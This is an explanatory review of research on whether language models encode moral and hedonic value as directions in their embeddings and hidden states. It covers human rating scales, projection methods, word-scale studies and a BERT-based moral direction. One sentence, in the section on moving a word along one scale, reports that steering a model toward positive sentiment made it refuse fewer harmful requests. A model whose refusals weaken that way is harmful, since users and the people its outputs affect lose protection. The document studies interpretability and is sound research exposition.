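# Moral and hedonic value as semantic dimensions in large language models

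## Scales of meaning in people and in language models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, represent words and sentences as long lists of numbers called vectors. Each vector is a point in a space with many dimensions, and some directions in that space act as scales. Words further along one direction name larger things, for example, and words further along another name kinder acts. Since 2021, researchers have looked for such scales for two kinds of value. Moral value is how right or wrong people rate an act or trait, and hedonic value is how pleasant or unpleasant something is for the person who experiences it. In ordinary speech, "good" can describe both an honest friend and a tasty dinner, and much of the research concerns whether models distinguish the two kinds of value.

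The idea that meaning has measurable scales comes from psychology, and so do the human ratings against which researchers check the models.

### How people rate words

The semantic differential is a questionnaire on which people rate concepts on seven-step scales between opposite adjectives. Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum (1957), in *The Measurement of Meaning*, used it to find out how many independent scales people need to tell meanings apart. They read 40 nouns to about 200 students, who wrote down the first adjective each noun brought to mind. They then made 50 scales, largely from the most common answers, such as good–bad, heavy–light and kind–cruel. Next, 100 students each rated 20 concepts, including LADY, BOULDER, SIN and TORNADO, on all 50 scales.

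Ratings on many of the scales were correlated. For example, concepts rated as kinder on the kind–cruel scale also tended to be rated as more pleasant on the pleasant–unpleasant scale. Factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying variables behind many correlated ones, gave three main factors. Evaluation (good–bad) accounted for 34% of the variance in the ratings, Potency (strong–weak, large–small) for 8% and Activity (fast–slow, active–passive) for 6%. About half the variance was left unexplained, and some of that was noise.

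Both moral and hedonic scales loaded heavily on the Evaluation factor. The loading, which is the correlation between a scale and a factor, was .85 for honest–dishonest, .83 for fair–unfair, and .82 for both kind–cruel and pleasant–unpleasant. The factor was large partly because of the choice of scales, since nearly half of the 50 most common adjectives were evaluative. But Evaluation still came first when Osgood and colleagues drew 76 scales from Roget's Thesaurus instead. This time they could also distinguish several "modes" within it, including "hedonistic goodness" (pleasurable, beautiful, sociable, meaningful). An earlier sorting of the original scales had also produced a "morally evaluative" cluster, but it included tasty along with fair and sacred, while honest fell in a different cluster with rich and beautiful. The early human data therefore gave some evidence of several kinds of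 good, but did not separate them clearly.

Later psychologists have mostly collected ratings of valence, the general positive or negative tone of a word, which *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) and other work match to Osgood's Evaluation. The English word lists have grown from 1,034 words in 1999 to 13,915 in a 2013 set by Warriner and colleagues and 20,007 in the NRC VAD lexicon of 2018, according to *Joint Emotion Label Space Modelling for Affect Lexica* (2019). Warriner's team asked people to rate "how you felt while reading each word", from happy to unhappy, according to the instructions reproduced in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024). This question is about the reader's mood, not about whether the thing is right or how it feels to the person it happens to.

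### Word tables, hidden states and embedding models

Computers can get something like these scales from text alone, because words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. GloVe, a method from 2014, tracks which words occur near one another in a large body of text and gives each word a vector, called an embedding, often of 300 numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar embeddings. Each word has exactly one embedding, whatever sentence it appears in.

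A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each in a similar table, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state, or residual stream activation. RoBERTa-base, a small model from 2019, has 12 layers and a table of 50,265 tokens with 768 numbers each. An embedding model works in much the same way, but instead of writing a reply it returns a single vector for a whole text, which a search engine, for example, can compare with others.

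A finding about one of these vectors need not hold for another. The word table gives "shoot" the same entry in "shoot a photograph" and "shoot a hostage", so it cannot represent a moral difference that depends on the object. But its entries are fixed weights, and Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, point out that relations in the table therefore influence everything the model processes. Hidden states can differ between the two phrases, but they also change with the layer, the token and the wording, and a scale found in the middle layers may be missing from the early ones. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) studies hidden states, using moral axes derived from short descriptions of behaviour. A sentence embedding also reflects context, but its developers trained it to put related texts near each other, so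 descriptions of a theft and of the return of a stolen wallet may be close together despite their moral difference.

It was an open question for a while how much meaning the word table holds, since it might contain only placeholders, with the layers supplying the meaning. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, sorted RoBERTa's table into 200 clusters and read through them. One cluster contained "horrible", "disgusting" and "terrible", and another contained "incredible", "fantastic" and "magnificent". The table therefore holds tone, but unevenly, since a third cluster put "sadness" and "anxiety" together with "excitement".

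### Finding a direction and reading a position

The simplest recipe needs only opposite words. Take the vector for "kind", subtract the vector for "cruel", and the difference points from cruelty towards kindness. With several pairs, average the differences:

d = average of (positive word − negative word)

The position of a word w along this direction is its projection:

projection = (w · d) / ‖d‖

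The dot product w · d multiplies the matching numbers in w and d and adds the results, and ‖d‖ is the length of d. Dividing by the length of w as well gives the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same direction).

Suppose a model had only two numbers per word, with kind at (4, 3) and cruel at (1, −1). The direction from cruel to kind, d, is then (3, 4), and its length is √(9 + 16) = 5. If nurse is at (0, 5) and guard is at (5, 0), nurse projects to (0 × 3 + 5 × 4) / 5 = 4 and guard to (5 × 3 + 0 × 4) / 5 = 3, so nurse lies nearer the kind end. Their cosines with d are 0.8 and 0.6. A word at (0, 10) would have twice the projection of nurse but the same cosine, because cosine does not depend on length.

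Projecting onto the vector for "kind" alone, without subtracting the vector for "cruel", gives guard 4 and nurse 3, which reverses their order. The two vectors have a good deal in common, such as encoding an adjective for people, and the subtraction cancels what they share.

Principal component analysis (PCA) does not require opposites. It finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the next one at right angles to it, and so on. Given the vectors for descriptions of a hundred good and bad deeds, PCA may return a direction from bad to good, but it may just as well return one from short sentences to long ones, since nothing in the method refers to morality. Someone has to examine the two ends of the direction and decide what to call it.

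A third option is a probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains on labelled examples, such as sentences marked right or wrong. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The weights form a direction. Probes tend to fit their labels well, but with 768 or more weights to adjust, a probe trained on a small set of examples can rely on any incidental feature that matches the labels. Only accuracy on new examples is therefore strong evidence, and even that can depend on an incidental feature the new examples share.

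### Animals by size and by danger

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, gave the founding demonstration that projection recovers what people know about things. A single distance between two word vectors cannot express that dolphins and alligators are similar in size but very different in danger. So they built a line for size by averaging the nine vector differences between *large*, *big*, *huge* and *small*, *little*, *tiny*. They did the same for danger and 15 other features. They then projected words from nine categories, such as animals, cities and professions, onto these lines, in 52 combinations of category and feature. For each combination, 25 people rated the same items on a slider from 0 to 100.

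The vectors came from GloVe, which was not trained on any ratings. For 34 animals, the correlation with human ratings was .67 for size, .60 for danger and .79 for wetness. The median correlation over all 52 combinations was .47, or .52 after adjusting for noise in the ratings. Using only one end of each scale, as with "kind" above, lowered the median to .06.

Some scales failed. For the same animals, the correlation was .08 for intelligence and .07 for weight, and the weight result is odd because the correlation for size was high. Disagreement among the raters does not explain the failures, and Grand and colleagues leave the reasons to later work. The results also depended on the source of the vectors. With the same ratings, the median correlation was .42 for BERT and .26 for ELMo, two models that compute a word's vector from its context, and .33 for word2vec, an older table of word vectors.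 A poor correlation may therefore result from the particular set of vectors used and be weak evidence about language in general.

The 17 features included valence but not morality. The correlation for valence was .64 for mythological creatures and .38 for professions. The items were things and people, not acts.

### Moral value, hedonic value and valence

Value is harder to define than size because the same words can refer to several different scales. Three invented events illustrate how these scales differ. The entries are guesses at how raters would answer, included only to clarify the terms.

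| Event | Moral value | Hedonic value | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman burns her hands pulling a stranger out of a fire | high | very low | mixed |
| A man steals a box of chocolates and enjoys every one | low | high | mixed |
| A woman wins the lottery | neutral | high | high |

The hedonic column describes the experience of the person acting in each sentence. The entries would be different for the stranger in the fire and the owner of the chocolates, so a rating question has to specify whose experience it is about. Valence is mixed for the rescue and the theft because a reader may respond to either the act or the sensation.

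A direction that runs from words like cruel, miserable and vile to words like honest, cheerful and lovely would probably match human moral ratings of ordinary words quite well, since most ordinary words are either morally good and pleasant or morally bad and unpleasant. But it would also place a lottery win, which is pleasant but not morally good, near the top of a supposedly moral scale. The more careful experiments therefore use items whose moral value and pleasantness differ, and they need separate human ratings for each. Some word lists include separate ratings of morality and pleasantness, as *The Words of Affectivity* does for 400 Polish adjectives.

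### Four tests for a value scale

To call a direction a scale of moral or hedonic value, a researcher has to show that it correlates with human ratings, including ratings of items that were not used to find it. No scale can agree with people more closely than people agree with one another. Grand and colleagues estimated this limit by splitting the raters into halves and correlating the halves' ratings. The median correlation was .94, well above the .47 they found between their scales and human ratings.

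The scale should also ignore attributes that have nothing to do with value, such as length, topic, grammar or how common a word is. Besides the clusters for tone, Grindrod and Grindrod found many that depend on capital letters or word endings, and one whose central words were "destroyed", "arrested", "attacked", "defeated" and "detained". Those words combine past tense with harm, so a direction drawn through them could turn out to measure tense. The usual safeguard is to compare sentences that differ in only one respect.

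The scale must also measure something distinct from other kinds of good. Its correlation with other value scales should be compared with the correlation in human ratings of the same items, not with zero, because people's own ratings overlap. *Ousiometrics* (2021) reports that even valence, arousal and dominance, which psychologists often treat as independent, correlate with one another in the NRC VAD lexicon. A model shows entanglement when two value scales correlate more strongly in the model than in the human ratings. *Value Entanglement* (2026) tests for this by asking models to rate sentences for moral, grammatical or economic value, one kind at a time.

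A direction can pass all of these tests and still have no effect on what the model writes. To test whether the model uses the scale, researchers change its hidden states. Steering adds some amount of the direction to them, and ablation removes the direction from them. In the two-number example, steering nurse by two units towards kind moves it from (0, 5) to (1.2, 6.6) and raises its projection from 4 to 6. Ablation moves it to (−2.4, 1.8) and reduces its projection to 0. Kozlowski and colleagues, whose main study compares 28 word scales with a human survey, make a similar change in the word table and then measure how likely the model is to pick "kind" over "cruel" for the altered word.

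A change in a model's answers is stronger evidence if an equally large push in a random direction does not change them, since a large enough push in any direction will disturb a model. An embedding model gives no answers, so a scale found in one can meet the other three standards but cannot be tested against this one.

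## Twenty-eight word scales compared with a human survey

Grand and colleagues recovered the size and danger of animals from GloVe, which is much older than the models behind today's chatbots, and none of their scales was moral. In August 2025, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline applied projection to the word tables of nine language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using 28 scales that included good–bad and kind–cruel. Like Grand and colleagues, they compared each scale with human ratings. They also tested whether the scales overlap in a model as they do for people, and whether the overlap affects the model's answers.

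### The survey and the antonym pairs

The human ratings come from a new version of a 1958 study, in the tradition of Osgood's questionnaire, that covered 360 words and 20 scales. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) describe the new survey in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*. It used the same words and scales, added 16 scales for social attributes such as free–unfree and equal–unequal, and surveyed 1,750 people who roughly matched the US population. Each person rated only some of the combinations, so about 24 people rated each word on each scale. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline kept 28 scales and 301 words that the models store as single tokens, which gives 8,428 average ratings.

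They built each scale from ten pairs of opposites by the averaging recipe of the previous section, but first divided each difference by its own length:

d = (1/10) × Σ (pᵢ − nᵢ) / ‖pᵢ − nᵢ‖

Here pᵢ and nᵢ are the vectors for the positive and negative word of pair i. The division gives every pair equal weight. Without it, a pair whose vectors lie far apart would dominate the average.

The method is adapted from *The Geometry of Culture* (2018), an earlier study led by Kozlowski. That study averaged six to ten pairs per scale because the average matched a survey better than any single pair did. In a word table trained on Google News, the masculine–feminine scale had a correlation of .88 with human ratings of 59 words. For the social class scale, the correlation ranged from .40 to .60 across four word tables.

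The quality of a scale depends heavily on the word pairs used to build it. text2map's *Juxtaposing “Anchor” Terms*, a tutorial for a text-analysis package, scores eight pairs for a soft–hard scale by how nearly parallel each pair's difference vector is to the others. The pair soft–hard scores 0.30, while delicate–dense scores about zero, unsurprisingly, since a thing can easily be both delicate and dense. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* reports that the standard method does not always work well, and improves it by adding human ratings to the word pairs. Adding ratings would have been awkward here, because ratings used to build a scale cannot also serve as an independent check on it.

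A direction built from few examples can change considerably with the choice of examples. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) built directions for 1,036 concepts from pairs of stories, one showing the concept and the other its opposite. With eight stories on each side, a direction already separated new stories well, but two directions for the same concept, each built from its own set of stories, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories on each side, the similarity rose above 0.9. These figures don't transfer directly to directions built from antonyms. Still, ten pairs may be enough to put words in roughly the right order but too few to fix the exact angle between two scales, and several of the results below concern such angles.

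### Agreement on single scales and on their overlap

The correlations between projections and human ratings mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the scale and the model, in line with the median of 0.47 that Grand and colleagues found for GloVe. At 0.7, the projection accounts for about half the variance in the ratings (0.7² = 0.49), and at 0.3 for less than a tenth. The word table therefore contains a good deal of what people know about these words, though on some scales the projections predict the ratings poorly.

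In the survey, words that people rate as kind also tend to get high ratings on good–bad. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline computed the correlation across the 301 words for each of the 378 pairs of scales, using both the survey ratings and the projections in Gemma-3-12B, a mid-sized model from Google. The two sets of correlations had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, so how closely two scales are related in the survey largely predicts how closely they are related in the model.

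The choice of words could explain some of this match. If everything on a list is either both kind and good or neither, kindness and goodness will look alike on any reasonable pair of scales. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with every token in the model's vocabulary, and the match fell only to 0.73. They also measured the cosine similarity between the directions themselves, which doesn't depend on a word list being scored. These cosines correlated at 0.76 with the human correlations, and the choice of words is less likely to explain that result.

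Many of the cosines are below 0.05, and many others lie between 0.1 and 0.3. Two random directions in a space of 3,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.02, so even 0.2 is a substantial overlap.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline call such scales "entangled", and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the word for any two directions that are not at right angles. The previous section used a stricter definition, in which entangled scales are more correlated in the model than in human ratings. The scales Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline tested do not meet it, because they were less correlated in the model than in the survey. Noise is a simpler explanation for this than the possibility that the word table separates kinds of good more cleanly than people do. A scale that correlates with human ratings at only 0.5 contains a lot of variation unrelated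 to its label, which usually weakens its correlation with other scales.

### Three components, and where taste falls

Since the scales overlap, fewer than 28 directions should be enough to summarise them. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline ran PCA on the projections, and the first three components explained about 40 to 55% of the variance. If the scales had been unrelated, three components would have explained about 11%. In the survey ratings, the first three components explained an even larger share.

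In the survey, the three components came out close to Osgood's Evaluation, Potency and Activity. The Gemma models agreed with people about the first and partly about the third:

| Component | Survey ratings | Gemma word tables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good–bad and sick–healthy; "fraud" and "thief" against "graceful" and "peace" | Good–bad |
| 2 | Power; "lazy" and "soft" against "sword" and "army" | Vibrancy; "plain" and "slow" against "spicy" and "charming" |
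| 3 | Activity; "plain" and "chair" against "tornado" and "puppies" | Roughly activity; "calm" and "slow" against "rapid" and "danger" |

The survey's good–bad component mixes moral terms ("fraud" and "thief") with an aesthetic one ("graceful") and a misfortune (being sick). A direction from "thief" to "peace" in a model may therefore be this general component, even if it is labeled moral.

The scales that contribute most to the vibrancy component are blank–colorful and bland–savory, and bland–savory is about the closest these scales come to the pleasure of eating. In the Gemma tables, then, at least one kind of pleasantness is partly separate from good–bad. This isn't enough to call the component a hedonic dimension. "Spicy" and "fiery" are at the same end as "charming", which suggests intensity as much as enjoyment, and a taste scale covers only a small part of what people find pleasant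 or painful.

PCA on 28 overlapping scales can only find what those scales have in common, so the result does not mean that a model's whole vocabulary fits into three dimensions. When *The Geometry of Culture* applied PCA to an entire word table with 300 dimensions, the largest component explained just 3.65% of the variance.

### Moving a word along one scale

Overlap between directions might be a harmless fact about the word table, with no influence on what the model writes. To find out, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline shifted a word's vector along one scale, left the rest of the model alone, and had the model judge the word on a different scale. They measured the judgement as the probability of one antonym relative to the other:

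P(beautiful) / (P(beautiful) + P(ugly))

Part of the outcome follows from geometry. Let a and b be two directions of length 1. If a word w moves s units along a, its projection onto b becomes

(w + s·a) · b = w · b + s × cos(a, b)

If soft–hard and beautiful–ugly have a cosine of 0.3, pushing "piano" two units towards soft also moves it 0.6 units towards beautiful. The model's answer may not change, though, because the dozens of layers between the word table and the reply could cancel the shift or make no use of it.

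The answers changed in proportion to the cosine. In the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, the most closely aligned pairs of scales showed average off-target effects of about 10 percentage points, enough to move a word from 55% beautiful to 65%. The effects were smaller in the 12B and 27B versions, but they were still proportional to the cosine, as they were in the Llama and Qwen models. This proportionality serves as a control, because a push that merely disturbed the model should have moved scales at right angles to it about as much as scales aligned with it.

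This makes it harder to show that a model uses a moral scale in particular. Suppose a researcher steers a model towards kindness and it then approves of more acts. The steering will also have moved the model towards good, and probably towards beautiful, so the change in approval may have little to do with kindness. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, earlier researchers found that steering a model towards positive sentiment had the side effect of making it refuse fewer harmful requests.

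Overlapping directions can still have distinguishable effects. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) selects directions by their effect on a model's output, and the directions it selects have clearly different effects, though the paper doesn't claim that they are at right angles. A nonzero cosine between a moral and a hedonic scale would therefore not show that a model fails to distinguish the two.

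### What whitening removes

One response to the overlap is to treat it as a measurement defect and correct for it. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that ordinary cosine similarity may be the wrong way to compare directions in a model. They propose a different measure, under which any two concepts are at right angles if they are "causally separable", meaning that each can change while the other stays fixed. For example, a word's language and its grammatical number are causally separable, since "cat", "cats", "chat" and "chats" cover every combination.

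In practice, the method amounts to whitening, which rescales the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction. Suppose a model represents each word with two uncorrelated numbers, and the first varies three times as widely as the second. If kindness points along (3, 1) and pleasantness along (3, −1), their cosine is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Whitening divides the first number by 3, so the directions become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine is 0. The first number represents what kind things and pleasant things have in common, and shrinking it makes the two scales look independent.

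Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline applied Park's transformation to the word tables, and the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. They argue that people draw on the shared variation when they rate words, so removing it makes the scales less like human ratings. On this view, some overlap between kind and good, or between good and pleasant, is part of what the words mean to people, and a model without any overlap would represent human meaning less accurately.

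The reading is reasonable, but the 20% alone doesn't establish it. Whitening also stretches the directions along which the vocabulary barely varies, and if those contain mostly noise, stretching them would also reduce agreement with people. The match of 0.76 between the model's cosines and the human correlations is better evidence, because noise would not reproduce the pattern of which scales go together.

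A later paper, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, objects that the orthogonality Park's group reported appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) similarly notes that even random concepts are nearly orthogonal when there are enough dimensions. Finding two whitened scales at right angles is therefore weak evidence that the model treats them as separate concepts.

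Moral and hedonic value are causally separable in Park's sense, as the rescuer with burnt hands and the happy chocolate thief show. But a model trained on text will learn whatever association the two have in ordinary use.

### From the word table to the hidden states

The 2025 study covers only the input table and single-token words. Kozlowski and Boutyline removed both restrictions in April 2026. They put each of the 360 words into four short prompts, such as a request to define the word. They then averaged the model's hidden states across all the tokens of each prompt, and then across the four prompts. They built 32 scales the same way, each from ten antonym pairs. They used layer 8 of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and layer 40 of a 70-billion-parameter one.

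The results were similar and somewhat stronger. Correlations with the human ratings ranged from above 0.3 to above 0.8. The first component again closely matched people's good–bad component. The second and third matched less well individually, but the three together spanned much the same space as the human components. When Kozlowski and Boutyline ran PCA on the directions rather than on projected words, three components explained over 45% of the variance in the small model and over 33% in the large one, compared with about 9% for directions at right angles to each other.

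The off-target effects also appeared in the hidden states. Here the push applied only to the tokens of the word being judged, so it could affect the answer only through the model's representation of that word. The side effects were much smaller in the 70B model than in the 3B model, but the intended effects were also about ten times smaller. The push had less effect on the larger model overall, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether its scales are more distinct.

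Other limits remain. All the raters lived in the United States, and averaging over 24 of them hides any disagreement about a word like "army". The items are still single words, so nobody rated an act such as keeping a promise or stealing from a friend. Of the scales the two papers discuss, kind–cruel is the closest to a moral one, but it measures kindness, which is only one part of morality. Kozlowski and Boutyline also dropped trustworthy–untrustworthy, which would have helped place honesty, because it was too similar to true–untrue.

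Even a good correlation on the kind–cruel scale could come from general goodness alone. Suppose people's ratings of kindness and goodness correlate at 0.8, and a model's good–bad direction correlates with the human goodness ratings at 0.6. That direction should then correlate with the kindness ratings at about 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, even if it contains no information about kindness beyond what kindness shares with goodness. This is well within the range that Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline report for their scales.

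## A right and wrong direction in BERT

The word scales in the previous section rank nouns and adjectives, but moral judgements are mostly about acts. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022) reported the first scale for acts in a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The study used BERT, which Google released in 2018 after training it on about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia. BERT fills in missing words rather than holding a conversation, and later models have superseded it. But the study gave later researchers the idea of a single moral direction and a simple way to look for one.

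### From questions to a direction

The same group had first scored acts by comparing a question with two possible answers. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, embedded a question such as "Should I kill people?" and computed

score = cos(question, "Yes, I should") − cos(question, "No, I should not")

A positive score means the question is closer to the "yes" answer than to the "no" answer. The score works only for questions with matching answers, so the 2021 study replaced it with a direction onto which any phrase can be projected.

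Schramowski and colleagues started from 64 verbs. Of these, 24 are friendly (such as hug, thank and volunteer), 24 are hostile (such as murder, slander and bully), and the other 16 are a mixture that includes eat, travel, lie and apologize. They put each verb into ten questions, among them "Should I lie?", "Is it okay to lie?" and "Is it polite to lie?". Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT with extra training for comparing sentences, turned each question into a single vector, and the average of the ten vectors represented the verb. They then ran PCA on the 64 averages and took the first component, m, as the moral direction. A phrase with embedding u gets the score

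score = (u · m) / |k · m|

where k is the embedding of "kill people", the phrase with the largest absolute score. Killing people therefore scores −1, and very good acts come out close to 1.

The first component accounted for 25.64% of the variance in BERT. This is not "the majority", as the paper calls it, but it is far above the average share of about 1.6% (PCA on 64 vectors gives at most 63 components). The second and third components had almost no correlation with human judgements (.03 and −.01). In the Universal Sentence Encoder, an older embedding model, the first two components accounted for only 12.11% and 7.86% of the variance, and the researchers found no single clear moral direction.

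### Two groups of raters

The first human judgements came from 29 students in Darmstadt, who answered 117 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 23 used a bare verb ("Should I kill?"), 82 added context ("Should I kill time?"), and 12 used be, become or have, which mean little alone. The researchers rescaled the share of yes answers from −1 (all no) to 1 (all yes).

Context changed the answers a good deal. "Killing" scored −0.9 but "killing time" scored 0.3, and "helping" scored 0.7 but "helping a thief" scored −0.7. The paper also reports a highly significant test of this effect, but the test is less convincing than the examples. It used the absolute size of each change, which cannot be negative, so ordinary noise in 29 people's answers would also have pushed the result above zero.

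The researchers then asked 282 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, the same questions. They kept 234 participants after excluding those who failed control questions or gave nearly the same answer throughout. These 234 came from ten countries, but 180 lived in Brazil, India, the United Kingdom or the United States. BERT's scores correlated at .78 with the students' answers and .79 with the online group's.

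| "Should I …?" | BERT's direction | Students | Online group |
|---|---|---|---|
| kill people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| kill time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| greet my friend | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| help a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| help old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| eat meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| have savings | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| have a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

The scores for killing time and killing people show that the direction reflects more than the verb. But some other scores are badly wrong. Helping old people scores barely better than neutral, and eating meat scores as badly as stealing. A correlation near .8 is possible despite these errors because many of the questions concern extreme acts. A scale that only separated greeting and hugging from killing and torturing would already correlate well with the answers.

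The human answers also reflect more than moral judgment. Nearly everyone said yes to having savings, which is prudent rather than virtuous. "Should I?" can be a request for any kind of advice, and the ten question templates include questions about whether an act is polite, desired or recommended. So the correlation is with general approval of an act, which includes moral approval.

Crude sorting is less likely to pass a test on pairs of similar sentences, such as one about shooting at a paper target 100 feet away and one about shooting at a person at the same distance. The direction scored the better act higher in 84.16% of 966 such pairs from an existing dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. The sentences in a pair share most of their wording, so topic and length can't explain much of this result. Tone can still explain much of it, because a sentence about shooting a person is grimmer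 as well as morally worse.

### What the choice of verbs built in

The moral direction that PCA found in BERT partly reflects the choice of verbs, even though PCA used no moral labels. Suppose that every friendly or hostile verb lies a distance Δ from the centre on a line from bad to good, and every other verb lies at the centre. The variance along that line is then the share of friendly and hostile verbs multiplied by Δ². In the study's list, 48 of the 64 verbs are friendly or hostile, so the variance is 0.75Δ². If only six were, it would be about 0.09Δ², an eighth as much. PCA's first component is the line with the most variance, so filling three quarters of the list with very friendly and very hostile verbs makes a good–bad line much more likely to come first. The question templates also make this more likely, because they keep everything except the verb the same.

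PCA could still have failed if BERT's embeddings barely distinguished hugging from murdering, because Δ would then be small and some other difference between the verbs would dominate. To test how much the result depended on their list of verbs, Schramowski and colleagues drew three random sets of 64 from the 1,000 most common verbs in English. The first component of each set accounted for only 14 to 15% of the variance. It correlated with the students' answers at .64 in one set, .60 in another and −.01 in the third, which nevertheless contained "kill", "suffer" and "confess".

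The paper uses these results to justify its hand-picked list, but the two moderate correlations may be more interesting. They suggest that in these embeddings, ordinary verbs often differ most in something evaluative, at least when they appear in questions that ask for approval. The third set shows that this doesn't always hold, and three sets are too few to estimate how often it fails.

In another check, the researchers built a direction from friendly and hostile verbs that were not in the original lists, and its scores correlated at .92 with the original scores. The direction is therefore stable, but both sets of verbs came from the same source and would share any bias in how that source selected them.

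### The sentiment objection

That source is the main reason to doubt that the direction is specifically moral. To compile it, Schramowski and colleagues took about 20,000 verbs from a word table and scored each by its average cosine with a list of positive words minus its average cosine with a list of negative ones. The positive list includes "vacation", "rainbow" and "diamond" as well as "honest" and "loyal", and the negative list includes "vomit", "cancer" and "poverty" as well as "murder". The 50 highest-scoring verbs, which they called Dos, include "brunch", "picnic" and "snuggle". The 50 lowest, the Don'ts, include "rot" and "suppurate" along with "torture" and "perjury".

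As a check, the researchers looked the verbs up in AFINN, a word list that rates valence from −5 to 5. The Dos that appear in AFINN averaged 2.34 and the Don'ts −2.37. They took this as confirmation that the split was sound, but it is equally good evidence that the verbs were split by valence, with right and wrong mixed in.

The individual scores support the same conclusion. *BERT has a Moral Compass* (Schramowski, Turan et al., 2019), an earlier version of the study, lists the raw scores for every verb and phrase. With the signs reversed so that higher is better, they range from about −9 to 8. Relaxing (5.0) scores higher than volunteering (4.7), helping (4.4) or caring (1.9). Having fun scores 3.8 and being moral 0.6. Eating dirt (−5.4) scores lower than lying to one's wife (−3.6), and travelling to Germany scores about the same as lying to one's husband (−3.0). Apologizing, which is usually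 right but seldom pleasant, scores −0.3.

This evidence fits a scale of pleasant and unpleasant associations better than a moral one. The strongest evidence for a moral scale is the phrase "killing time", which would land on the bad side if the direction simply added up the tone of each word, because "kill" is negative. This rules out a crude word count, but the direction could still track the tone of whole phrases, since "killing time" has a harmless tone and also describes a harmless act.

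Testing acts that are right but unpleasant, or wrong but pleasant, would distinguish between the two explanations. The 117 questions include few such acts, and the study did not measure how much of the .78 correlation would remain after controlling for valence. *Value Entanglement* later included a roughly similar control, using morally neutral sentences that vary in valence.

### A filter for another model

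Schramowski and colleagues also used the direction to filter the output of GPT-2, a text generator from 2019. GPT-2 picks its next token from a list of likely candidates. The researchers scored the text so far together with each candidate and removed candidates that brought the score below zero, but always kept at least five. They had GPT-2 continue toxic prompts several times each. It produced at least one toxic continuation for 71% of the prompts without the filter and 31% with it.

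This makes the direction useful, but it is weak evidence about whether BERT itself uses it. The filter works outside GPT-2, and the researchers did not add the direction to BERT's hidden states or remove it from them. They did ask BERT to fill in the missing word in sentences such as "Stealing money is a … behavior", and its top prediction was "criminal". For helping old people, though, it ranked "dangerous" above "good". Testing whether these answers depend on the direction would require removing it and checking whether "criminal" became less likely. The GPT-2 result doesn't settle the sentiment question either, because insults are negative in tone and the researchers compared their filter with a word blacklist and several other methods of reducing toxicity, but not with a plain sentiment score.

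### The same method in five languages

In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) repeated the procedure in Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German. They machine-translated the verbs and questions and compared the scores with the human answers that Schramowski's group had collected. They first used ordinary BERT-type models and averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in a question. This mostly failed, as ten of the 15 combinations of model and language gave correlations between −.2 and .2, and only three exceeded .6. The correlation for the standard English BERT was −.13.

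They then trained the models further on pairs of sentences that agree with or contradict each other, as was done for Sentence-BERT. The correlations rose to between .74 and .86 in all five languages. The 2021 result is therefore more a finding about Sentence-BERT than about BERT. The extra training contains no moral labels, and it may only have made existing information easier to find. But training a model to tell agreement from contradiction could itself make its representations of kind and cruel acts more distinct, and the experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

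Every comparison used the same human answers, and nobody was recruited specifically for speaking Arabic or Czech, so the high correlations also do not show that the models have learned the norms of five cultures.

Hämmerl and colleagues next scored film subtitles and read the translated pairs whose scores differed most, so their examples are the worst cases. Many of the errors came from single words. "Traitors like you!" got a positive score in English, probably because of "like you", while the German version got a negative one. A multilingual model gave the German for "pure poison" a score of 0.65, apparently because the German word for poison is "Gift". The English BERT gave "They're dying to meet you" a score of 0.73. Hämmerl and colleagues note that the right score is arguably neutral, since the sentence is friendly but has little to do with morality, and the sentiment objection predicts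 that such sentences will score too high.

They also tried the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people about concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. They first removed "not" or "never" from two statements, because the models handle negation badly, and they reworded others. Still, no model's pattern of scores matched the average human answers from any country in the comparison. The statement "It is better to do good than to do bad", which the questionnaire includes to catch inattentive people, got scores from −0.55 to slightly above zero.

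A single axis also cannot represent an act as both caring and disloyal. Researchers have since fitted separate directions for concerns such as care and loyalty, and *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that these directions share a common component but remain distinct.

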